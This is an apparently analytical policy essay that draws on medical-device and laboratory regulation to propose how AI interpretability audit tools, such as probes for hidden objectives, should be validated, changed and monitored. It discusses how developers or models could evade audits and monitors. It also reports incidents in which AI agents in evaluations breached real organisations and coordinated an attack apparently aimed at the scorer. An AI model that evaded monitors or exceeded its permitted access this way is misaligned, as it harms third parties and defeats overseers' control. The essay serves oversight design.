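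CLIA oversight of Theranos worked in the end, but customers had been receiving results for almost three years, and the decisive inspection followed a letter from an insider. The case is often cited as an argument for FDA review of laboratory-developed tests, and a reviewer would presumably have asked for accuracy data before the first sale. Laboratories can fairly reply that Theranos was a fraud and broke existing rules. The main defect, its machines' inaccurate measurements, was also one that CLIA is supposed to detect.

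An AI developer could evade inspection in the same ways, by showing inspectors its published tools but not the one that informed the release decision, or by taking a proficiency test with a better tool than it normally uses. Inspectors would need a complete list of the tools used in each decision and the raw logs of those tools' control runs. Employees would need a safe way to report problems.

### Who should review a laboratory's own test

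The FDA announced in 1996 that it had authority over laboratory-developed tests but would not exercise it, according to McGuireWoods' *Regulation Versus Overregulation of LDTs*. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Clinical Tests* (2014) explains that most genetic tests never went through FDA review because laboratories had developed them for their own use.

One argument for ending this policy was that the tests had changed. Shuren and Hughes argued in January 2024 that the original exemption covered simple tests made in small numbers for local needs, whereas some newer ones reach patients on the basis of unfounded claims. They also considered the policy unfair, because a manufacturer must convince the FDA that its test kit works while a laboratory offering a competing test need not. As a result, companies have less reason to develop kits that every laboratory could use.

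Laboratories replied that an in-house test is part of medical practice. The Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP) argued that specialists with years of training and legal responsibility develop and perform these tests, and that CLIA already gives CMS enough authority to deal with any serious problem. In a later proposal, AMP (2015) suggested handling clinical validity through an updated CLIA and warned that splitting oversight between two agencies would be inefficient. AACC, a society for laboratory medicine, reported that the American Hospital Association and the American Medical Association also preferred improving CLIA to expanding the FDA's role.

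Congress tried to settle the matter with the VALID Act, which would have put kits and in-house tests under one system run by the FDA, but left the act out of its spending bill at the end of 2022. The FDA listed features that recurred in proposals for regulating these tests, including oversight according to risk, independent review of some tests before use, reports of harm and an exemption for tests already in use. The proposals differed over which agency should be in charge.

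The FDA then acted alone, issuing its rule in May 2024. Judge Sean Jordan of the Texas court struck the rule down on 31 March 2025, accepting much of the laboratories' argument. He held that a laboratory-developed test is a professional service and not a device, so Congress had not given the FDA power over it.

In *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025), the rule that restored the old wording on 19 September 2025, the FDA estimated that the country would lose about $3.7 billion a year in benefits from the change and save about $1.4 billion in costs. The ranges overlap, running from $1.0 billion to $11.8 billion for the benefits and from $0.7 billion to $3.9 billion for the costs. The FDA acknowledged that it had not counted effects on innovation.

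In *Ten Words We Won't Miss*, a post on an FDA law blog, Gonzalez (2025) welcomed the acknowledgement and recalled that the laboratories had accused the agency of understating the costs by several orders of magnitude. That cannot be literally true, because a thousandfold error would put the annual cost at about $1.4 trillion, roughly a quarter of US health care spending.

New York takes a middle course by requiring laboratories that test samples from New York patients to submit evidence for many of their in-house tests to state reviewers before using them. The July 2026 request by CMS and the CDC for comments suggests that federal officials may also be considering a larger role for CLIA.

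### Are in-house tests worse?

The evidence is mixed. In 2018 Annette Kim and colleagues compared 6,897 proficiency-test answers from laboratories looking for mutations in three cancer genes. Laboratories using in-house tests and laboratories using FDA-approved kits were both right more than 97% of the time. But more than 60% of the laboratories with approved kits had changed the approved procedure, so in practice many of their tests were in-house tests too.

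Pfeifer and colleagues (2022), whose study Shuren and Hughes cite, found much worse results. They engineered human cells to carry particular cancer mutations, prepared them like tumour samples and sent them, along with altered data files, to laboratories that used in-house tests. Of the 19 laboratories that analysed both, seven found every mutation and nine made five or more errors. Most errors were missed mutations, which could put a patient on a drug that would not work. The mutations were often present in only 5% or 15% of the DNA, so the exercise was harder than a typical proficiency test.

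Zehir and colleagues reanalysed the results in 2024 and defended the laboratories, noting that the samples were artificial and that the laboratories had done well on ordinary proficiency tests. AI researchers have the same debate about models with planted behaviours, which may be difficult or easy for reasons unrelated to real cases.

Shuren and Timothy Stenzel reported in 2020 that 82 of 125 applications from laboratories for COVID-19 tests had problems in design or validation. This supports outside review, but the laboratories were working in an emergency, and the finding does not show how often manufacturers' applications had the same problems.

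Together, the studies suggest that good laboratories can match approved kits on routine samples, but their performance varies more on hard ones. A routine proficiency test would not reveal that variation. The FDA's reviewers might, because they can ask, before anyone uses a test, how it performs at its detection limit.

### Teams that build and run their own audits

The people who design an AI developer's probe usually also choose its threshold, check its accuracy and run it on the model, as with a test that a laboratory develops itself.

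The laboratories' best arguments are also fairly strong for AI audit tools. A probe has to be fitted to one model's activations, so a standard kit would be of little use. The people who know the model best work for its developer. Requiring prior approval of every tool could delay improvements that make audits more accurate.

Comparing AI audits to laboratory-developed tests makes AI developers seem more closely supervised than they are. A laboratory that runs its own test still needs a certificate, a qualified director, daily controls and regular inspections, while an interpretability team needs none of these. If a regulator treated audits exactly like laboratory-developed tests, oversight would increase.

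The other difference is in the incentives. A laboratory tests someone else's sample and usually earns the same fee whether the result is positive or negative. A developer that audits its own model loses money if the result delays the model's release. Hiring an outside firm removes only part of this pressure, because a developer that chooses and pays its auditor can also replace it. Having an outside firm run the developer's own probe also would not show whether the probe works.

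A regulator could begin with proficiency testing. It wouldn't need to see a developer's trade secrets or decide whether an audit tool is a product or a service, the question on which the FDA lost in court in Texas. The testing would apply equally to internal teams and outside auditors, including any that California designates under SB 813, and a poor score would be hard to dismiss.

### Audits that met the standard and still fell short

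Police laboratories have faced a similar issue with probabilistic genotyping software, which helps analysts interpret crime-scene DNA when several people's DNA is mixed together. The software produces a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence would be if the suspect had contributed to the sample with how probable it would be if they had not. Before using the software in real cases, a laboratory has to validate it on samples it has prepared itself.

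Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, examined these validations as a form of audit. They compared five public reports, all on a program called STRmix, with ASB 018, a national standard published in 2020. They listed the standard's requirements and searched each report for any passage that could count as meeting each one. All five reports could pass as compliant but fell short of what the standard was meant to achieve.

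The most important input to the software is the analyst's estimate of how many people contributed to the sample. Two of the laboratories gave the software the true number, which nobody knows in a real case, so their validations did not test the analyst's estimate. At a laboratory that used its analysts' estimates, the analysts undercounted the contributors in 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and some of these errors led the software to miss true contributors. AuditBench has a similar simplification, because the auditor is told that every target has a planted behaviour.

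Laboratories also avoided defining failure. At one, the software's error rate reached 1.3% for false positives and 16% for false negatives. The laboratory concluded that the software had performed "as expected", although it had not stated what it expected. None of the five laboratories used the errors it found to identify the kinds of sample on which analysts should not use the software. Several suggested that a trained analyst would notice a mistake, but did not test this. Sample sizes also varied widely. To check whether repeated runs agreed, one laboratory used a single mixture and another used eight.

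Jin and colleagues traced these gaps to the wording of the standard. It requires laboratories to "address" accuracy and to "consider" the effect of a wrong count of contributors, and a single sentence can satisfy either requirement. It calls for "sufficient" studies without defining the word. It also doesn't specify who must do the work. Some reports carried the copyright of the organisation that develops the software, and according to one laboratory's memo, this organisation had submitted the summary and data. The developers may therefore have performed part of the audit of their own product.

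The study has limitations. Jin and colleagues deliberately interpreted the requirements as loosely as the wording allowed, and a real assessor might be stricter. Three of the five reports were written before the standard existed, and only one claims to follow it. About 91 American laboratories use STRmix, so the five reports may not be typical. The study still shows that the wording permits weak audits, and that a laboratory could meet the standard without changing what it already did.

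The consequences can be serious because judges rely on compliance. In one federal case, the court counted the software's compliance with ASB 018 and similar standards in favour of admitting the evidence. In others, a laboratory had set written limits on the samples it could analyse reliably, and courts enforced those limits by excluding results that fell outside them.

Jin and colleagues recommend that standards specify who must do each task, set a minimum amount of work and require the intermediate steps that make a claim checkable. They also want people other than a standard's users to help write it, such as defence lawyers for DNA evidence. For interpretability audits, those people might include independent researchers and organisations whose members the model could harm. If only developers and auditors wrote the standard, they would probably ask for flexibility, and an auditor could then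 comply by "considering" false alarms. It would be much harder to comply without doing the work if the standard required auditors to audit at least 20 ordinary models and report how many the tool flagged.

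## Handling changes and reporting failures after acceptance

A performance study describes one version of a tool at one time. Afterwards, developers will improve the tool, AI companies will replace the models it examines, and some of its mistakes will appear only in use. FDA rules cover both the changes a manufacturer may make to an accepted test and the failures it must report.

### When a change needs a new application

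The maker of a test cleared through the 510(k) route must apply again before making a major change to the test's intended use or any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. The maker decides whether a change is that significant. If it decides the change is not, it keeps its written reasons on file, and the FDA might not read them until an inspection years later.

A seemingly trivial change to a test's instructions can require a new application. Magellan Diagnostics makes LeadCare II, an analyser that measures lead in blood. The instructions that the FDA cleared in 2005 let users test a sample as soon as they had mixed it with a reagent. In late 2016 the company told users to let certain samples of blood from a vein stand for four hours before testing, because the analyser could otherwise read too low. The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2017) to Magellan treats this instruction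 as a significant change that required a new 510(k).

Magellan's own form classed the change as needing advance submission to the FDA, but staff noted on it that the change should be handled through a malfunction report. For a sister product, LeadCare Ultra, staff gave answers that called for a submission but then recorded a decision that only documentation needed updating.

Developers of audit tools would face the same judgement whenever they moved a probe to another layer or adjusted its cut-off, often while a release was waiting. The FDA's criterion would suit them, but letting a developer apply it alone is risky. A regulator could require a log of all changes, including those the developer considered minor, and check a sample of them.

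### Changes approved in advance

Companies that make AI software want to retrain it regularly, and a new application each time would take months. To avoid this, the FDA introduced the predetermined change control plan in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. The company submits the plan with its original application. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains that the company can then make the changes the FDA has authorised without applying again. The FDA reissued its guidance as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

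Sandalow, Adams and Loud (2025), in *FDA Oversight*, list what a plan must contain:

- a description of the planned changes, including which parts of the device may change and how often;
- a protocol for making and testing each change, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests and what the maker will tell users;
- an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits of the changes against their risks and explains how the maker will deal with problems.

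In 2020 the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, AI software that coaches nurses and doctors through taking heart ultrasounds, with a plan for later modifications. A hypothetical example in the agency's 2019 proposal shows the limits of such a plan more clearly. In it, software monitors the vital signs of intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when one becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain it on data from more hospitals to reduce false alarms without missing more emergencies. The protocol would fix the test data and the pass marks. The impact assessment would consider, for instance, whether fewer false alarms overall could hide more missed emergencies among children. If the retrained software could also predict instability before it began, the plan would not allow the maker to sell it for that purpose, because prediction would be a new use.

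Sandalow and colleagues add that every change under a plan must keep the device at least as safe and effective as before. The law also limits the gradual decline in safety and effectiveness that can occur when each new product only has to match the last one, because later applicants may compare their devices only with the version that existed before the plan's changes.

Plans work less well when nobody can list the changes beforehand. In its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA asks what should happen when the scope of future modifications is uncertain, according to Digital Health Insights. Lenz points out that the FDA's quality rules require a maker to verify a device again after a design change, but a generative device's performance can drift without one. Part of the drift may come from another company's general-purpose model underneath the device, and Katten's *FDA Seeks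 Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI* notes that monitoring may have to cover that model as well as the maker's own software.

An audit agent that runs on a commercial model has the same dependence. Its plan should name the exact version of every model it relies on and treat a supplier's update like any other change.

### Changes to the tool and changes to the target model

A developer can change the audit tool, the model under audit, or both, and each change calls for a different test.

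| What changes | Nearest equivalent in a laboratory | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The team rebuilds a probe with new examples | A new batch of reagent | Control samples and the check of the cut-off |
| The team replaces the probe with an activation oracle | A different test for the same substance | The whole performance study |
| The developer fine-tunes the target model | The same blood in a different tube | Control samples, and the full test if scores have moved |
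| The developer trains a successor model | A new specimen type | A bridging study |

A specimen type is the material a laboratory tests, such as blood, urine or saliva. The FDA clears a test only for named specimen types, because the surrounding material can affect the reading even when the substance being measured is the same. LeadCare gave falsely low results with blood from a vein, but the FDA found no sign of this problem with blood from a fingertip.

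A new model generation raises a similar difficulty. The probe is still supposed to detect dishonesty, but the network is new. The old probe will not run if the new network's layers have a different width. Even if the widths match and the probe produces a number, the new model may represent dishonesty in another direction or layer.

Fine-tuning is a smaller change, and its effects are easier to overlook because the old probe keeps running. Even a new collection tube can make a blood test inaccurate. The FDA's *Risk of False Positive Lead Test Results* reports that in 2025 LeadCare gave falsely high results with one brand of fingertip collection tube made by another company.

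Suppose a probe flags transcripts that score above 50, and a model's ordinary transcripts have normally distributed scores with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10. The probe flags about 1 in 740 of them. If fine-tuning raises the mean to 30, the probe flags about 1 in 44, and the reviewers would notice because they would have 17 times as many flagged transcripts to read. A 10-point fall in scores would be harder to spot. A dishonest transcript that used to score 55 would score 45 and go unflagged, and the reviewers would see only that there were fewer flags, which they might take for good news.

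In their proposed guardrails for automated interpretability, Barez and colleagues advise regulators to re-evaluate earlier analyses whenever the analysis pipeline improves or a developer fine-tunes the target model. They also recommend keeping versions of each analysis so that others can reproduce it, testing the pipeline on features with known explanations, and reporting its estimated error rate with every finding. This advice is sensible, but they do not specify how much fine-tuning makes an old result unreliable. Developers adjust their models often, so repeating the full analysis each time would be impractical. It would be easier to run a smaller check after each adjustment and repeat the full analysis only when the check fails.

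### What a bridging study would compare

A bridging study links the evidence for an old version of a test to a new version, so the maker does not have to repeat the whole clinical study. To add a specimen type, a laboratory typically collects the existing and new types from the same people at the same time, tests both and compares the paired results, paying particular attention to those near the cut-off.

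No single "patient" can supply both halves of such a pair for two model generations. The closest substitute is a common recipe. Researchers could take the training data that planted a behaviour in the old model, use it to plant the same behaviour in the new one, and build a probe for each model by the same approved procedure. They would then compare:

- which planted behaviours each probe found;
- how many sham-trained models each one flagged;
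- how much the scores varied across rebuilds;
- where ordinary transcripts scored relative to the cut-off.

Suppose the researchers plant 30 behaviours in each generation. The old probe finds 27 and the new one 24. Both find 23 of the same behaviours, only the old probe finds 4, only the new one finds 1, and both miss 2. If the probes were equally good, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be 0.38 under the standard test for paired results, so a developer might report no significant difference. But the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a gain of about 4 percentage points to a loss of about 24. The researchers should decide beforehand how large a loss they could accept, for example 10 points, and require that the interval include no larger loss. With 30 behaviours, the new probe would have to do as well as the old one on nearly every case to pass.

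The recipe may also work differently on the new model. The same documents might plant a behaviour more weakly, or a more capable model might hide it better, so the researchers would have to check that the behaviour appears about as often in both models. Otherwise a difference in the probes' results could come from the models rather than the probes.

### A change plan for a probe

The following draft covers the invented probe that trained auditors use alongside behavioural tests to help judge whether a release candidate from the M family has a hidden objective:

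After acceptance, the developers may retrain the probe on more examples of the same kind, move it to another layer, and reset its cut-off by the method in the original application. Any change to the probe triggers a full test, as does any new model generation. After any further training of the target model, the auditors score 2,000 stored transcripts again, and a shift of more than 5 points in the average also triggers the full test. For this test, a team that does not work on the probe keeps 60 recipes, each for planting a different hidden behaviour, and 60 matching sham recipes. It applies them to copies of the current model and does not show them to the probe's developers. The probe fails if it misses more than 6 of the 60 planted models or flags more than 3 of the 60 sham-trained ones. The developers may rebuild it and try once more, but after a second failure they must stop using it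 and apply again. After any failure, the auditors re-examine every model still in use that the failing version scored below the cut-off. The main risk is that retraining to reduce false alarms may make the probe miss weaker signals, so the team reports misses separately for each planting method.

Only the recipes in the test set stay fixed, because the team has to make new planted models for each generation. Preparing 120 copies of a leading model would be expensive, so the plan has a cheaper check for routine fine-tuning. That check would miss a change that affected scores on dishonest transcripts but not the average score, so the stored transcripts should include known lies, and the auditors should track the scores on those lies separately.

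The limit on misses separates good probes from poor ones fairly well. If the 60 cases are independent, a probe that detects 95% of hidden behaviours has a 97% chance of staying within the limit, compared with 61% for a probe that detects 90% and 3% for one that detects 80%. The limit on retries is just as important, because a developer who could try ten independent builds, each with a true sensitivity of 80%, would have about a 27% chance of getting at least one through by luck.

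A developer must also not change the acceptance criteria after seeing the results. In September 2013, some results from Magellan's study of LeadCare Ultra failed the company's acceptance criteria. According to the FDA, the final report recommended widening the criteria, and the company put the product on sale that month.

### What makers must report

Once a test is on the market, its maker must keep a file of complaints, meaning any written, electronic or spoken allegation of a deficiency in the product's quality, reliability or performance. The maker must evaluate each complaint and decide whether to report it to the FDA. A complaint can escape this process if staff file it as something else. The FDA found that when a customer reported different results from LeadCare Plus and another analyser, Magellan logged this as a help-desk request and had no record that anyone had considered reporting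 it to the agency.

| Duty | Trigger | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Standard report | A possible link to a death or serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause one if it happened again | 30 calendar days |
| Urgent report | A reportable event that calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial public harm, or a written request from the FDA | 5 working days |
| Report of a correction or removal | The maker corrects or withdraws a product to reduce a risk to health | 10 working days |
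| Ordered follow-up study | The FDA requires surveillance of a class II or III device, for example because its failure could have serious consequences | A plan within 30 days and a start within 15 months |

The malfunction rule would be especially useful for audit tools because it applies even when no one has been harmed. If a probe missed a planted behaviour that it had previously found, the developer would have to report the failure even if that version of the probe had never cleared a dangerous model.

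Manufacturers start most recalls themselves, and the FDA ranks recalls by seriousness. A class I recall is the most serious kind and means the product could well cause serious harm or death, whereas class I devices are those with the lowest risk.

The system depends on people noticing faults and reporting them. In 1986 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals were reported to the FDA. Congress has since required hospitals to report some of them, but under-reporting remains a recognised weakness. The reports also do not show how often people used the device without trouble, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them alone.

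False negatives are probably the least reported errors. Doctors usually order another test after a worrying result, which may expose a false positive, but they seldom retest after a reassuring one, so they and the patient may never suspect an error. An audit's mistake in clearing a model would be hard to detect for the same reason.

### The lead test that read too low

Lead can permanently damage a child's brain, and the CDC recognises no safe level in the blood. More than half of all blood lead tests in the United States between 2013 and 2017 used LeadCare II, mostly with blood from fingertips. Laboratories used the larger LeadCare Ultra mostly for blood from veins.

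Magellan Diagnostics learned in June 2013, while the FDA was still reviewing LeadCare Ultra, that the product could give falsely low results, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts (*Magellan Diagnostics Sentenced for Concealing Malfunction in Lead Testing Devices*). Magellan told neither the FDA nor its customers, and its risk analysis for the product did not list falsely low results as a hazard.

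Customers found the fault themselves. In August 2014 two of them complained that they got higher readings when they repeated a test. In October a third compared LeadCare Ultra with its existing analyser, as a laboratory should before adopting a new test, and found a difference. Magellan's first risk assessment rated the problem as negligible. In November it wrote to customers about an "infrequent occurrence", advised them to wait 24 hours before testing a mixed sample, and said it had not seen the problem in its clinical studies before release.

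According to the letter, only about 2.5% of patients' results might cross 5 micrograms per decilitre, the level at which doctors took action. That figure reflects the low prevalence of high lead levels, which makes the fault look small. In a group of 10,000 patients, about 250 would have lead above the level. If the test missed 100 of them, 40% of the people who needed help would not get it, even though only 1% of all results would be wrong.

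Magellan filed its first report with the FDA in April 2015. RAPS (2017) described it as 201 days late. The FDA's *Cover Page for April 2015 MDR*, published with the report, notes that the company had rated the risk as low and claimed that the 24-hour wait reduced it to zero. The cover page adds that the FDA typically received between 800,000 and 1,000,000 such reports a year. The agency warned the public two years later.

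The FDA also had a chance to catch the fault in 2015, when it reviewed LeadCare Plus, another product in the family. Jeffrey Shuren later said that Magellan had not conveyed the risk during that review, according to RAPS's *FDA Warns of False Results With Common Lead Test*. The company had added the 24-hour wait to the proposed label and called its revisions "minor updates". Magellan's own tests in 2013 had pointed to the same fault in LeadCare II, but the company did not tell the FDA until November 2016.

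Magellan also did not show that the waiting time worked. In January 2017 a customer who had waited the full 24 hours still got low results. The company confirmed the complaint in February and closed its corrective action in March without checking whether the remedy was effective.

On 17 May 2017, almost four years after Magellan first learned of the fault, the FDA warned laboratories to stop using any LeadCare test on blood from a vein. A class I recall followed, and the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall LeadCare Blood Lead Testing System* (2017) shows that it ended only in July 2021. The FDA's *Safety Issue on Magellan Diagnostics LeadCare Testing Systems* identifies one cause outside the product, the rubber stoppers on some collection tubes. They released gases that dissolved in the blood and bound tightly to the lead, making it harder for the test to detect.

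Health officials then had to decide which old results to recheck. The Minnesota Department of Health asked for repeat tests for children under six and for women who were pregnant or breastfeeding, if a LeadCare test on blood from a vein had shown less than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre. This was efficient because the fault made results too low, so high results did not need checking for that reason, and officials could concentrate on the people whom a missed case could harm most. A developer that discovered a fault in a probe could likewise start with models that are still in use, have wide access to other systems and had scored below the cut-off, but only if it had kept a list of the models each version of the probe had examined.

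The penalties came much later, beginning in October 2024, when a federal court fined Magellan $21.8 million and ordered it to forfeit $10.9 million and pay at least $9.3 million to patients. Its former chief executive, Amy Winslow, received a year of home detention and a $10,000 fine in October 2025, according to *Three Former Executives for Magellan Diagnostics Sentenced for False Statements* from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts. The chief operating officer received nine months of home detention and a $20,000 fine. The director of quality assurance, who had pleaded guilty to making false statements, received a year of probation, including six months at home, and a $600 fine. The company's payments may deter others, but the individual sentences were light for a fault that gave thousands of patients false reassurance.

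### How a missed finding would come to light

LeadCare's customers discovered the fault because they could repeat the test and compare the results with those of an established method. Repeating an audit would expose an unstable probe but not one that missed the same thing every time, and auditors have no established method for comparison. Barez and colleagues warn that interpretability tools can fail silently. A monitor whose features no longer track a dangerous concept stops raising alarms without producing an error message.

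Developers would have to look for missed findings deliberately, for example by examining a random sample of what the tool has cleared. If experts read 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts that a probe scored as honest and find no lies, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of the cleared transcripts contain a lie that a careful reader would recognise. The same method is weak for whole models. If thorough audits of 20 cleared models found nothing, the 95% upper limit on the share with a hidden objective would still be about 14%, and even a thorough audit may miss a hidden objective.

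The overlap between two imperfect methods can also show roughly how many violations both missed. Biologists count fish in a lake this way, by marking and returning one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second. Suppose a probe finds 40 real violations in a collection of transcripts, a behavioural monitor finds 30, and 20 appear in both lists. The probe found two-thirds of the monitor's violations, so if it also found two-thirds of all violations, the total is about 60. Together the two methods found 50, which leaves about 10 that neither caught. This calculation assumes that the methods miss violations independently. Violations that a model conceals well are likely to escape both, so the true number is probably higher than 10.

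Better audit tools may reveal mistakes in earlier audits if the evidence still exists. A developer could keep a copy of each released model, the version of the tool that examined it, and the audit's transcripts and scores, then repeat the audit when the tool improves. This would follow the advice to re-evaluate earlier analyses. Storing a model is cheap compared with training one, although each copy could be stolen.

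The remaining route is an incident, in which a model does something that its audit gave no reason to expect. An incident can reveal an objective only if the model acts on it and someone notices. If the developer reduced monitoring because of a clean audit, both may happen late.

### What a report on a failed audit should contain

Two incidents in 2026 show what such a report would need to record. In July, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had likely carried it out. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real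 organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported.

Neither incident was itself a failed interpretability audit, and flaws in the test environments were part of the immediate cause. But after each one, the developer should ask whether an earlier audit should have warned of the problem. Investigators could run the audit tool again on the model's activations from the incident. If it raises an alarm, the tool can detect the behaviour and the original audit did not include the conditions that produced it. If the score stays below the cut-off, either the tool misses behaviour it should detect or the behaviour falls outside its intended use.

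METR's account suggests how the last of these could happen. METR concluded that the attack seemed primarily aimed at understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked. A probe for a hidden long-term objective might correctly find none in agents that broke the rules while pursuing their immediate task. The developer would then need a different tool, because retraining the old one would not help.

A useful report would contain at least the following:

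| Entry | Why investigators need it |
|---|---|
| Exact versions of the tool and the target model, with the original score and cut-off | To repeat the audit |
| The audit's intended use and the inputs it covered | To tell a wrong result from a question nobody asked |
| How the conditions of the incident differed from those of the audit | An audit of one agent may not show what hundreds do together |
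| When the developer first learned of the problem, and from whom | To expose any delay, since Magellan knew of its fault more than a year before customers complained |
| The tool's result on records from the incident | To separate a blind spot from a gap in coverage |
| Other models that the same version examined | To decide which audits to repeat |
| The remedy, and evidence that it works | Magellan never verified its 24-hour wait |

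The coverage entry should be precise. For example, Barez and colleagues recommend stating that auditors found no deception circuit among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores (a measure of influence on the output), rather than that none exists. If an incident occurs later, readers can see whether the audit had examined the relevant part of the model.

Developers will hesitate to file reports that could count against them in court. The FDA's form addresses this by stating that a report is not an admission that the product caused the event. A regulator of audit tools could adopt the same wording and, as the FDA did with Magellan's report, black out customers' names before publication. It would also have to withhold details that could help someone evade the tool. Laws and proposals on AI incident reporting mostly concern harm done by models, so a regulator would probably need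 a separate form for audit tool failures.

The FDA's deadlines would need to be shorter. Major releases can be only three weeks apart, so a developer with 30 days to report a faulty probe could rely on its results to release another model before reporting the fault. Five working days would be a better limit whenever the same version of the tool has examined a model that is in use or awaiting release.

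## Where a standard for audit tools could enter current AI law

A rule requiring developers to report a faulty probe within five working days needs an agency to receive the reports, and no US agency has that job. California has come closest, since in September 2026 it began to regulate the people who audit AI models. Illinois, Congress, the European Union and several standards bodies have also dealt with audits or evaluations of advanced models, and most of their schemes have a point at which a regulator could ask for evidence about the tools used.

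### California's two auditor laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. According to Mondaq, they make California the first state to regulate who may conduct AI audits. SB 813 creates a voluntary title, independent verification organization (IVO), for auditors who convince the state of their expertise. AB 1405 requires auditors to register.

Under the final text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency had until 1 January 2028 to write the rules for becoming an IVO. An applicant must describe its qualifications and list the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it proposes to use. Evidence about audit tools would naturally go here, but the applicant only has to name the tools. The law does not require an error rate, results on models whose true state is known, or repeated measurements. The applicant must also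 supply any documents the agency needs to check that the application is accurate, but an application can pass this check even if a probe it lists is inaccurate.

The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess the risks of a model, employs people with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. Its procedures for suspending an IVO must cover poor documentation, lapses in cybersecurity and conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the IVO's competence. An auditor that kept using a probe after learning that it missed planted behaviours would probably risk suspension, but one that had never tested the probe might not.

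Many interpretability audits may fall outside both laws, which define a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A search for a hidden objective would have fitted an earlier draft of SB 813 much better, because that draft covered audits of whether the model itself met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. Under the final wording, interpretability audits are connected to the laws through SB 53, California's main safety law for advanced models, which requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing their risks. If a developer's framework relied on interpretability evidence, an auditor checking compliance would have a reason to examine the tool behind it. The IVO title is a little broader, because it depends on expertise in assessing the risks of a model.

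The legal benefit of an audit shrank as SB 813 went through the legislature. Under the first version that dealt with AI, private bodies would have certified models, and a developer sued over an injury could have used the certificate as a defence. The next version reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut. Under the final law, an audit that followed a standard identified by the agency is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to Mondaq, the exact meaning is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

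A court that gives weight to an audit should know how often the auditor's tools are wrong. The DNA cases are a warning, since a federal court counted compliance with a loosely worded standard in favour of admitting the software's results. A developer could make the same argument using an IVO standard that never mentions error rates, although opposing lawyers could ask about them.

AB 1405 applies more widely. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit in California without registering. Auditors must file a standard operating procedure that refers to applicable standards, such as those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They may not evaluate their own earlier work or audit a company in which they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity.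 They also may not assign anyone who was materially responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the past 12 months. Licensed accountants count as meeting some of these requirements.

Two of the law's duties would be especially useful for a tool standard. Every audit report must describe the audit's limitations, which could include what the tool did not cover. Auditors must also keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. If those documents recorded each tool's version and scores, the state could trace every model that a faulty tool had examined, as Minnesota's health officials had to trace old lead tests. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that a federal bill on the same subject also needs such records, and that oversight begins too late without them and truly independent verification.

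On 18 September Newsom signed an executive order that moved up the agency's deadline for publishing its IVO requirements to 1 May 2027. The deadline for the registry is less clear, because Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027. SB 813 requires the agency to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Anyone who wants applicants to submit evidence about their tools would have to persuade those groups within a few months. The agency must also review its requirements regularly, so it could revise them later.

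### Audits that developers cannot refuse

No California law yet requires a developer to hire an IVO. In Illinois, SB 315 will require annual audits from 2028. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the Illinois and New York frameworks as inspired by SB 53. That approach lets companies design their own safety practices and lets public bodies check their claims. The report argues that California still needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. Annual audits would be too infrequent to inform most release decisions.

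The federal FRONTIER Act contains the strongest terms on methods, but it is only a bill, introduced on 23 July 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to retain a licensed IVO. The IVO would report to the developer and the Department of Commerce at the same time, at least every six months.

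An applicant for a licence would submit a plan listing its methods, a requirement worded as in SB 813. Unlike SB 813, the bill would let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security grant the licence only after finding every element of the plan adequate to ensure that the models the IVO assesses achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines that level as the point where a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which resembles the FDA's definition of a safe device. An official who applied this wording strictly would have to judge each audit tool. But the bill does not define "adequate" or name any kind of evidence, so the standard would depend on regulations that the Under Secretary must write within 180 days.

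The bill would also require the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected against catastrophe. In the second case, the IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer had failed to carry it out.

Accidents alone would be a slow way to find bad verifiers. Suppose an IVO has five clients, each with a 1% chance per year of a catastrophe that the IVO should have prevented. The IVO has about a 61% chance of getting through ten years without one, and an IVO whose clients face twice that risk has about a 36% chance. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that an IVO is the better of the two. The Under Secretary would learn more by having another team repeat a sample of audits.

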